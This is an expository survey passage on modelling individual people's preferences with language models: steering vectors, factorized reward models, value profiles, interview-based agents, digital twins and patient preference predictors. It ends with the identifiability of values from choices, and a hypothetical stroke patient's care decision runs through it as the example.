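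Developers can also combine dials. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness on an adapted personality questionnaire, and subtracting the second from the first kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness. But the dials are not entirely independent. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction, perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy. A developer who turned up nervousness to match an anxious patient could also make the persona slightly careless, and would have to correct for it.

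A larger difficulty is that none of the ten traits is about living at home or living longer, so two equally agreeable and conscientious women could want opposite things after a stroke. In principle, the same procedure could produce a vector for attachment to one's home, because it only needs a description of the trait. But somebody has to think of the trait first, just as an interviewer has to think of the right attributes to ask about.

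### Settings learned from many people's answers

The alternative is to find the dimensions in data, by looking at which answers tend to go together. Most of this work grew out of reward models. A reward model gives each response a number, higher for responses that people prefer, and developers use these numbers to train chatbots. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model gives both responses about the same score, which suits neither user. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but few people would answer enough questions.

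Researchers learn the dimensions from a large group and use a new person's answers only to find that person's position on them. *PAL* (2024), for example, learns a small set of prototypes, which are points in a space of possible preferences. It represents each person by an ideal point, a weighted mix of the prototypes, and predicts that the person will choose whichever response is closer to that point.

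VPL, the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses a neural network called an encoder to turn a person's answers into a latent, a short list of numbers that represents the person. A second network uses the latent to score responses. The encoder can stop distinguishing between people, and the second network then predicts the population's usual choice for everyone. Xu and colleagues had to work around this known fault in their own system.

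Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a simpler design. Their system learns a set of B reward functions that everyone shares, and describes each person by B weights:

person's reward = w1 × R1 + w2 × R2 + ... + wB × RB

During training, the system fits the shared functions and each person's weights together, using data from many people. For a new person, it freezes the functions and fits only that person's weights.

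Suppose training had produced just two functions, one that gives higher scores to a longer life and one that gives higher scores to familiar surroundings. Two years at home score 0.4 on the first and 1.0 on the second, while five years in care score 1.0 and 0.2. If the patient's weight on a longer life is w and her weight on familiar surroundings is 1 - w, home scores 1 - 0.6w and care scores 0.2 + 0.8w. She prefers home if w is below 0.57, so knowing w would be enough to predict her choice. Learned functions have no such labels, so a developer has to work out afterwards what each one gives higher scores to, which may not correspond to anything with a name.

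This approach can greatly reduce the number of answers needed from each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested the same general idea on users outside the training data. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, its method predicted their preferences 10 to 15% better than a single shared reward model. The measure was AUC-ROC, which shows how well a model's scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. A separate model for each user did poorly because it had to learn everything from that user's few answers.

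Reusing dimensions learned from other people makes this method efficient, but it also means the method can describe a new person only as a mixture of those dimensions. In LoRe, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so if every shared function gave a higher score to a longer life, no choice of weights could describe a patient who dreaded living longer. LoRe could describe her only if other people's answers had already produced a function that gave a longer life a lower score.

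PAL, VPL and LoRe produce utility functions. The main difference from preference elicitation is that these methods learn the functions' attributes from data. A developer can use one of these functions to pick the best of several responses that a language model has written, but the function doesn't by itself change the model's persona. To change what the model writes, the developer also has to turn the person's position into an intervention on the model.

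### Finding the settings that fit one person

Whichever way the dimensions came about, the fitting problem is much the same. The developer has a record of the person's choices and looks for the settings a under which the model would have been most likely to make them:

misfit(a) = sum of -log P(her choice, given the question and a)

best a = the value that makes misfit(a) + c × a² smallest

The term -log P is zero when the model is certain to make the same choice as the person, 0.69 when it has an even chance of doing so, and 2.3 when the chance is one in ten. It is therefore largest when the model is confident in the wrong choice. The second term penalises extreme settings, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If there are several settings, a² becomes the sum of their squares.

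Suppose a developer has one dial for independence and three of the patient's past choices. She preferred three years at home to six in care, she turned down the care home near her daughter, and she let her daughter take over her bank accounts. The first two suggest that she valued independence, and the third suggests the opposite. The table shows invented probabilities that the model would make each choice, with c set to 0.1.

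| Setting a | P(home over care) | P(turning down the care home) | P(handing over the accounts) | Misfit | Misfit plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2.05 | 2.95 |

A setting of 2 fits the three choices best, but 1 is better once the penalty is included. The penalty works like the starting probabilities in preference elicitation, keeping the estimate close to a default until there is enough evidence to move it. If the developer had thirty choices in the same proportions, the misfit at each setting would be ten times as large while the penalty stayed the same, so the best setting would be 2.

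The search changes only *a* and leaves the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, so one copy of the model can serve any number of people. The number of answers the developer needs depends on the number of settings and how good the default is. Real systems replace the simple penalty with other restrictions, such as a limited range for the dial or a penalty for moving far from a first guess.

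### A search based on personality questionnaires

Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to 325,505 real questionnaire records. Of these, 307,313 came from people who had completed two questionnaires on the five broad traits, one with 120 questions and one with 300. The other 18,192 came from a questionnaire on the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For the five broad traits, the researchers used a person's answers on the shorter questionnaire to make a model predict that person's answers on the longer one. For the Dark Triad, they used 18 of a person's answers to predict the remaining 9. They tested the method on 300 representative people from each group.

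Personality Activation Search looks for directions that suit one person. It runs statements from that person's questionnaire through the model, each followed by a "Yes" or a "No", and records the activations of every attention head. Attention heads are small components, many to a layer, that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, a simple classifier learns to tell the two kinds of activations apart. The method then adjusts the heads whose classifiers do best on examples kept back from training, and each classifier supplies the direction of the adjustment. A single number between 0 and 10 sets the strength of all the adjustments, and the method finds it by trying values and narrowing the range around the best one. The method stores about 1,000 numbers per person.

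The answers were on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the person's, from 0 for a perfect match to 4 for the worst possible miss. The average misses on the eight traits added up to 8.89 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2024, or about 1.1 points per question. Putting sample answers in the same model's prompt gave a total of 11.15, and DPO, a common way of training a model on preferred and rejected responses, gave 12.97.

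An average miss of 1.1 points is not very impressive, because a program that always chose the middle of the five options would miss by 1.2 if people's answers were spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues also claim that their method outperforms GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, but in their own figures GPT-4o had a lower total error, 6.81, when its prompt included sample answers. The two were practically level on the five broad traits, with totals of 4.41 for the activation search and 4.42 for GPT-4o, but the activation search missed by almost twice as much on the three Dark Triad traits. One possible reason is that safety training makes a small model hard to move towards unpleasant characters, as Feng and colleagues' trouble with the "self-interested" dial suggests.

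In a smaller test, the researchers checked whether people would notice the difference in everyday use. Each evaluator spent ten minutes on the 120 questions, and the researchers adjusted the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct to match that person's answers. The evaluators then compared the adjusted and original models' responses to 300 general requests, without being told which was which. They preferred the adjusted model 38% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and rated the two equal in the remaining 31%. Personality probably matters little for most general requests.

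### From survey answers to a steering vector

The questionnaires in that study mostly measure what someone is like, whereas VISTA, the system from Xu and colleagues, starts from survey questions about religion, politics, ethics and other subjects on which people's values differ. VISTA also combines the two kinds of dimension by learning its dimensions from many people's answers and then converting a person's position on them into a steering vector.

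An encoder like VPL's converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines these lists into a latent of 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. Because one encoder serves everyone, VISTA improves the latent for each individual with 100 small adjustments that make that person's recorded answers more probable. A penalty keeps the result close to the encoder's original estimate. To keep the encoder from producing latents that don't reflect differences between people, the researchers also trained it on invented people who gave the reverse of a real person's answers and whose latents had to be reversed too.

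A second network, a hypernetwork, turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector. VISTA adds this vector to the activations at the tenth layer of a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct while the model answers. The vector always has the same length, so only its direction varies between people. The dimensions have no names, but the researchers could interpret the main direction afterwards. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes, it ran from secular to traditional religious views and was also associated with opposition to immigration. For people the model had not been trained on, the steered model's positions on this scale had a correlation of 0.73 with their real positions.

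The researchers trained VISTA on 3,956 British and American respondents and tested it on 848 others. The encoder received about 130 answers from each test respondent, and the steered model had to predict that person's other answers. It was right 64.9% of the time when steered with the person's own vector, compared with 63.3% with the average person's vector and 62.6% with someone else's. The person's own vector therefore improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

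The result looks weaker beside two other predictors. Always predicting the majority's answer would have been right for 73% of the held-out answers, eight points better than the steered model. VISTA's own value model, the small network that scores answers directly from the latent, was right 78.9% of the time. The latent's 32 numbers therefore contain a good deal of information about the individual, and much of it is lost in steering the language model. A hospital that only wanted to predict survey answers would do better to use the value model alone.

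People who disagree with the majority are harder to predict. PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans, covers opinions on medicine, science and risk, and general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is a safe place. Xu and colleagues gave VISTA each person's 18 answers about the world and had it predict their opinions. Personalisation raised accuracy by 11.2 points when the respondent held the minority view but lowered it by 3.7 points when they held the majority view, because steering sometimes changed an answer that was already right. Overall accuracy still rose by 2.0 points, even though majority answers were more common. Even with personalisation, the model predicted only 24.4% of the minority answers correctly.

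The researchers compared VISTA's choice of questions with adaptive testing by measuring how much a person's full set of answers improved the predictions, then what share of that gain each method achieved with fewer questions. On the World Values Survey, VISTA achieved 43.5% of the gain after one question and 70.1% after two. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, having achieved 93.5%. Adaptive testing stopped after an average of 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2%, or 42.2% at the best of five stopping thresholds. An appendix gives slightly different figures for adaptive testing, but their maximum, 34.8%, is still far below VISTA's result.

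Part of the gap arose because the adaptive test placed everyone on a single scale, which cannot capture someone who is devout, left-wing and suspicious of science, however well the program picks its questions. The gap was also smaller than the percentages suggest. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of adaptive testing, which implies that even the full questionnaire raised accuracy by only about three points. On PrimeX, the two methods achieved 62.5% and 58.3% of the gain, a difference that was not statistically significant.

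Eight questions would be a reasonable number to ask a patient. Eight were enough in the test only because thousands of other people had each answered well over a hundred, and because the only things to predict were answers to the survey's own questions. The test doesn't show how many answers would have been needed from the stroke patient to predict one decision about where to live.

### Steering or simply describing the person

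Instead of tuning persona dimensions, one can put what one knows about the person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the same model the respondent's answers as text. On World Values Survey questions that divided people, prompting was right 55.2% of the time and VISTA 55.5%, effectively a tie. On PrimeX the difference was 0.4 points. VISTA did clearly better, by almost ten points, only on a third dataset, in which simulated people chose between dishes that differed in spiciness and in how vegetarian they were.

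The difference was easier to see when the model wrote about the PrimeX topics in its own words. When the prompt contained the person's beliefs, 77.6% of the texts recited them, whatever the subject, compared with 0.9% of VISTA's texts. Prompted texts about pensions or medical costs, for example, would begin with a remark about everything happening for a reason. VISTA's texts also matched the person's real opinion more often than the prompted ones, but by only 2.7 to 4.3 points.

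Other tests measure how strongly a model expresses a trait or an emotion. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompting, steering and further training on four language models, and found prompting the most effective overall for both personality traits and emotions. For example, when they tried to make a Llama model express a particular emotion, a prompt with sample texts succeeded in 87.3% of open-ended responses, while the best steering method that kept the writing fluent succeeded in about 75%. Stronger steering at every layer reached 92.4%, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

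Feng and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026, by a narrow margin. On a benchmark of about 90 situations for each of the five broad traits, their trait vectors scored an average of 9.60, compared with 9.43 for a prompt with a written description of the trait and 8.39 for a prompt with a single adjective. Much of steering's apparent advantage can therefore depend on how carefully researchers write the prompts they compare it with. Personality Activation Search scored 6.93 in the same test, well below the single-adjective prompt, although it had beaten prompting on the same Llama model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

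Those two results may not conflict, because the studies used different scoring criteria. Feng and colleagues gave higher scores to stronger traits, while Zhu and colleagues gave higher scores to closer matches with a real person, who is seldom as outgoing or as nervous as possible. Persona matching requires a close match, which gives steering one advantage: a developer can set a vector's strength to any number, whereas a prompt has to use words such as "slightly" and "strongly". Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that steering gave finer control over intensity. So far, this finer control has not produced clearly better predictions of real people's choices than a prompt containing the same answers.

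A model has to process a prompt with 130 answers again for every question, while a steering vector adds almost no computation. But steering requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't usually have for the most capable commercial models. Prompts work with any of these models, and GPT-4o's result on the personality questionnaires suggests that a better model with a simple prompt can achieve much of what careful tuning does.

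Both approaches also change things the developer did not intend to change. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that making models joyful also made them less careful about privacy and easier to mislead with false statements, while making them angry made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information. If the patient had been a cheerful woman, a persona that matched her mood could therefore be worse at spotting an error in the account of her condition that it had to base its decision on.

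## Models built from a person's own words and records

A prompt can include much more than survey answers. A developer could give a language model the stroke patient's letters, her medical records or a transcript of her talking about her life, and ask it what she would choose. The developer could also condense this material into a short description first, or train the model on it. These are all forms of persona matching, but the developer has no settings to adjust, because the model has to infer the persona from the material.

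### Compressing past ratings into a value profile

A value profile is a written description of a person's values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) treats writing one as a compression problem. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short text about the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, reads that text and a new question and gives a probability for each possible rating. The decoder is not given the past ratings, so all its information about the person comes from the text.

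To measure how much survives the compression, the researchers use the -log P penalty on the decoder's predictions:

information in a description = average penalty without it - average penalty with it

share preserved = information in the profile / information in the past ratings

Suppose the average penalty is 0.90 when the decoder has no information about a person, 0.70 when it is given her past ratings, and 0.75 when it is given her profile. The ratings contain 0.20 units of useful information and the profile contains 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the useful information in the ratings.

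Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the information in the ratings on four large datasets. One recorded Americans' opinions, another people's judgments of hate speech, and a third their judgments of toxic conversations. The fourth, on moral judgments, is weaker evidence about individuals because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate rater. Demographic facts such as age, sex and religion contained much less information than the profiles, except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was so informative that demographics contained more.

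The 70% is a share of the information in the ratings, which may not have been much, and the raw ratings still gave better predictions than the profiles. The main reason to use profiles anyway is that people can read and correct them. The patient could have read hers before the stroke and crossed out a wrong sentence. This would help only if the decoder's predictions followed from the words, so Sorensen and colleagues showed another model two profiles and the prediction made from each. It matched each profile to its prediction 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, although the researchers had picked profiles with very different predictions. They left the question of whether people feel that their profiles represent them for later work.

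### Inferring a persona from a preferred answer

An encoder normally works from several ratings, but Balepur and colleagues gave a language model only a single choice between two responses. They had the model describe one user who would prefer the chosen response and one who would prefer the rejected one. GPT-4o then read each description and guessed which response that user would want. It guessed correctly 91% of the time with descriptions from the largest Llama 3.1 model. Human raters found the users who would prefer the rejected responses almost as plausible as the others, but less common.

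The researchers then trained a smaller model to tailor its responses to these descriptions. Eight people wrote 144 descriptions of their own and judged that this model met their needs better than one trained on the same choices without personas. This is useful for people with unusual preferences, which ordinary training tends to leave out.

Passing the test doesn't show that the inferred personas accurately describe the people who made the choices. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what to eat and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may want vegetarian food, or may just like enthusiasm or short answers. All three descriptions explain the choice, so they would all pass.

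More choices from the same person should narrow this down, but a model may still write a generic description. In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), language models read examples of responses that a famous person would supposedly prefer, then described that person without being told the name. The researchers compared each description with a reference that GPT-4 had written after being given the name. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, a small model's descriptions scored 0.23 against the right person's reference and 0.22 against a random person's. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26. Counting shared words is a crude test, but such small gaps suggest that the descriptions contained little about the individual. The preferences were also GPT-4's guesses, since none of the 50 famous people took part.

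### Interviews and normalized accuracy

People can explain themselves more fully in an interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To build an agent for each participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

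The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Participants answered the questions twice, two weeks apart, and often gave different answers the second time. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the agent's score by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves

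The agents agreed with participants on 68.85% of the answers, and participants agreed with themselves on 81.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. The agents got almost a third of the answers wrong, but news of this study often reports only the 0.85, which can be misread as the share they got right.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone is torn on a question and says yes three times out of four, at random. Two of their answers will agree 62.5% of the time, while an agent that always predicts yes will be right 75% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.2 (75 / 62.5). An agent that scores near 1 may therefore still have room to improve on questions where people waver.

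Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 0.71, so the interview closed about half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. Agents given a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 0.70. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 0.79. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest evidence of its kind, but points out that it compared recorded answers and did not ask people close to the participants to judge the agents. Someone close, such as the stroke patient's daughter, might notice mistakes that survey questions would not reveal.

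### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers and companies often call a model of a particular person a digital twin. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 lets anyone build twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. In the first test, the twins predicted answers withheld from them with 72% accuracy, which made them 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. But the test did not compare the twins with personas built only from demographic information.

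In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on new questions. They invited the same people back for 19 studies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered as each person's twin. The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

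| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with GPT-4.1 answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Two and a half hours of someone's answers made predictions barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Correlation did improve, though it remained weak. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using two similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while the twins built from their answers give 3 and 5. Both methods miss by one point for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order. The correct order would help a researcher who wants to know which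 people feel less in control, but not a hospital that needs one patient's answer.

The twins' answers were also closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 answers, but ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best overall results, and it raised the correlation only to 0.23. A summary one-tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well, so the amount of text doesn't seem to have limited the results either.

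The newest results are more encouraging. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and looked for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had described. People matched their own earlier answers to the General Social Survey 80% of the time. Given only demographic facts, the model matched the person on 61% of answers and matched a simulation with no personal information on 75%. Given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched the person on 73% and the simulation with no personal information on 64%, so the richer material made it more like the person than like the model's default.

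Most of that improvement did not come from the newer model. With the interview alone, accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as in 2024, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers had since removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. Adding survey answers to the interview raised accuracy by about three points. In the earlier version, interviews were more useful than survey answers, but in the revision the two were equally useful on this survey. The researchers had withheld more of the related answers in 2024, which may explain the difference.

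The two teams' results differ partly because they asked their models to predict different things. Park and colleagues predicted answers on subjects that the interview and the rest of the survey had often covered. By their own count, the interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about subjects missing from the twins' data. Their demographic personas were also harder to beat because they included religion, income and education. Park and two co-authors have a financial interest, since they founded a company that sells simulations of this kind after the original analysis and before the revision.

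The usefulness of the stroke patient's records therefore depends heavily on their subject. An interview transcript could be very informative if it included her description of how her own mother fared in a care home. Six thousand words about her career and politics might improve the model's predictions little more than her age and religion would.

Hours of self-description did not help simulations predict what people did in economic games, the part of Park and colleagues' study in which participants had something at stake. Participants played five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The simulations were off by 0.27 with demographics and by 0.29 with the interview and survey answers together. People who played again two weeks later differed from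 their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was room for the simulations to predict better. The researchers attribute the simulations' errors to hyper-rationality, a tendency to choose whatever earns the most money.

### The personalized patient preference predictor

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor for cases like the stroke patient's. It would be a language model trained on material specific to one patient, such as her writing and earlier treatment decisions. It might predict her preferences more accurately than Rid and Wendler's survey data on similar people, and its answer might also reflect her reasons.

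The benchmark is the accuracy of human surrogates, which Shalowitz and colleagues put at 68%. Park and colleagues' agents achieved 69%, but this does not show that the agents are as good as relatives. The survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, compared with half the time when the question is whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment. The surrogate figure is also not adjusted for patients who change their answers. If patients repeated 80% of their own answers, surrogates would have a normalized accuracy of 0.85, the same as the interview agents. A fair comparison would need the same patients, questions and correction for both.

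Marchegiani objects to predicting a patient's choices from irrelevant habits. A personalized predictor could avoid this objection if it relied on reasons the patient had given. If a letter explains why she dreaded care homes, though, her doctor can read it and doesn't need a predictor. The predictor would be most useful when her reasons are scattered across thousands of messages, or when she never discussed the decision. In the second case, the model has to infer her answer from other things she wrote, and it may instead predict what the average person would choose.

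The digital-twin results suggest where such errors might occur. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They were less accurate on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and seemed to favour that answer. If a patient privately wanted to spend her savings on her own care, her twin's answers might therefore give more weight to leaving money to her daughter. Twins' answers were also more favourable to algorithms in hiring than those of the people they modelled. If the same is true of algorithms in medicine, a twin would give a biased answer when asked whether the patient would have wanted an AI to decide for her.

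It is still unclear whether the predictor would work, because the evidence on treatment choices comes from other methods. Cheng's experiments with GPT-4 and the Swiss survey study used structured answers rather than a patient's letters or conversations. Earp and colleagues' comparison of artificial predictors with human surrogates was still only a proposal in 2026.

### Guardian Angels

Gwern's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised 2026) proposes a model that would keep learning from one person for years and do much of that person's work, whereas a patient preference predictor would be trained once, for a few decisions. The model would first be trained on everything the person has written, such as emails, chat logs and notes, and then on each new message and correction. When its prediction of what the person would want was uncertain, it would send them a question and train on the answer,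 so that they never had to answer the same question again.

Gwern prefers training to prompting because a prompt has no lasting effect on the model, so the work of correcting a chatbot is lost if the correction disappears when the session ends. He also argues that a prompt mostly helps a model find patterns it has already learned, so no number of examples will make it reproduce a person who is unlike anything in its training. As evidence, he reports that current chatbots imitate him badly even with 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of his writing in the prompt.

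The system would use several separately trained copies of the model to predict what the person would want. If the predictions differed, indicating uncertainty, the system would prompt the person for an answer. Gwern expects frequent questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones each day. He thinks questions are much more informative than a passive record of someone's life, because most days are predictable.

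The proposal also works only if the amount to learn about a person is manageable. Gwern claims that the major differences between people, including their moral values, "require perhaps kilobits of information". An answer on a five-point scale provides up to 2.3 bits, so about 430 perfectly chosen questions could provide one kilobit (1,000 bits). That kilobit would only locate the person among the possibilities the model had already learned in training, and couldn't describe a person from scratch.

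Some results fit this claim. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave each group a single value profile, predictions on the opinion survey and the toxicity ratings were about as good as with individual profiles. Choosing one of eight groups takes only three bits. On the hate-speech ratings, however, the eight groups preserved much less of the information, so the number of bits needed depends heavily on what one wants to predict.

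The digital twin results are a reason not to read too much into the small number. If 500 answers in Twin-2K-500 had all been on a five-point scale, they would have provided up to 1,160 bits of information, yet the twins were hardly more accurate than demographic personas. Real answers overlap and so provide less than this maximum, and better questions or a better model might have made the twins more accurate. A questionnaire on moral values would also miss facts about the patient's life, such as the forty years of marriage she spent in her house.

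Researchers have tested several of the components separately. Gwern cites work from 2019 and 2024 in which training a language model on text as it arrived improved its predictions of what came next. He also cites work in which groups of models gave good estimates of their own uncertainty. He acknowledges that a model often learns less from training on a document than from having it in its prompt, so he proposes having the model write summaries, paraphrases and questions about the person's material and training on those as well.

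The complete system remains untested. Gwern was exploring a prototype in the summer of 2026, with a model of under 100 billion parameters and about a gigabyte of his own chat logs, essays and comments. He plans to measure how well it predicts comments it has not seen, but a model could do well on that by copying his style. In a second, harder test, he would give the model a one-sentence topic and see whether it wrote an essay he could publish under his name without heavy revision. This would test whether he endorses what the model writes as well as whether it can predict him, but only for one person, who has spent years archiving his writing partly for this purpose.

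## What a person's choices cannot reveal about their values

Even unlimited answers and records would leave some uncertainty about a person's values, because the same choice could reflect her values or a mistake.

To state this precisely, let θ stand for everything in a model that determines a person's choices, such as her utilities and the error parameter b in the logistic formula. Two settings, θ1 and θ2, are indistinguishable if

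P(choice | question, θ1) = P(choice | question, θ2)

for every question anyone could ask and every answer she could give. Her values are identifiable if no two settings that give her different values are indistinguishable. When two settings are indistinguishable, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of both by the same number after each answer, so the odds between them never change. An interviewer who starts out thinking one setting twice as likely as the other will still think so after a thousand questions.

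### When the ambiguity is harmless

Some settings predict the same choices and lead to the same decisions, so there is no need to distinguish them. The logistic formula uses only the product b(u(A) - u(B)). If option A is worth 3, option B is worth 2 and b is 1, the product is 1 and the person chooses A 73% of the time. If A is worth 6, B is worth 4 and b is 0.5, the product is again 1. Doubling every utility and halving b therefore changes no prediction, and neither does adding the same amount to every utility. Decisions also stay the same, because A is still the better option after either change.

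Researchers deal with this by fixing the scale. In the stroke patient's utility function, a year at home counts as 1 by definition. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes the sizes of a decision-maker's main preference weights add up to 1, because otherwise nobody could tell stronger preferences from more precise choices.

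Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for whether ambiguity about a reward function is harmless in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that would produce the same data as the person's true one also leads to the same result when used for that purpose. The same data can therefore be good enough for one use but not for another.

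### Two explanations of the same choices

Suppose that an interviewer asked the patient hundreds of questions before her stroke, each offering h years at home or c years in care, and that her answers fit this formula perfectly:

P(home) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(h - 0.25c)))

One explanation is that she is strongly attached to her home. A year in care is worth 0.25 of a year at home to her, and b is 1. Another is that she is afraid of the move. A year in care is really worth 0.5 to her, but when she chooses, fear makes her count every year at home double, and b is 0.5. The two explanations give the same product:

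attachment: 1 × (h - 0.25c) = h - 0.25c

fear: 0.5 × (2h - 0.5c) = h - 0.25c

Suppose a woman chooses years at home over years in care. She may value years at home more, or she may be choosing out of fear, and no choice between the two can show which explanation is right. An AI could still reach different conclusions about what would be best for her depending on which explanation it accepts, because if it thinks she is afraid, it would correct for the fear and give years at home no extra weight.

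| Years at home | Years in care | Probability that she chooses home | Better option if she is attached to home | Better option if she is afraid of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 | Care (2.5 against 1) | Care (5 against 1) |
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | Home (2 against 1.25) | Care (2.5 against 2) |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 | Home (3 against 2) | Care (4 against 3) |
| 4 | 6 | 0.92 | Home (4 against 1.5) | Home (4 against 3) |

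The recommendations differ whenever care offers between two and four times as many years as home. The real decision, between two years at home and five in care, falls in that range.

An AI that only had to predict her choice would not need to know which explanation was true, because under either one it would predict home and expect to be right 68% of the time. A persona that matched her choices perfectly would also choose home 68% of the time, but the match would be no evidence that the persona shared her values. The AI does need to know which explanation is true if it is supposed to do what is best by her own values, including when she would have chosen badly.

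Many explanations besides these two fit her answers. If fear multiplies each year at home by k, her answers determine only b × k and b × q, not b, k and q separately. They fix the ratio q/k at 0.25. If k is 4, then q is 1, and she would be just as well off in care as at home.

But the hospital only has to find out whether k is above 1.6, which would mean that fear inflates her years at home by more than 60%. If it is, q is above 0.4, and five years in care are better than two at home.

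### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, this would not be enough to determine the person's values.

They call this complete description of behaviour a policy, π. They explain it with a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

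The argument begins with a short proof that every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π. So no behaviour could refute the claim that the patient most wanted to live in a care home and that every return to her house was a failure to get what she wanted.

An AI that acts on the wrong reward function could achieve much less than it would by taking the best course of action. This shortfall is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

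The obvious response is that such planners are absurd and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct three absurd explanations that are almost as short as any explanation could be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just outputs her behaviour.
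- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and the planner always takes the worst option.

Given a description of a person's behaviour, a program needs only a few extra lines to produce each of these explanations. No explanation that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because it must also reproduce that behaviour. Every plausible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse of what she seems to want and always chooses the action least likely to achieve it.

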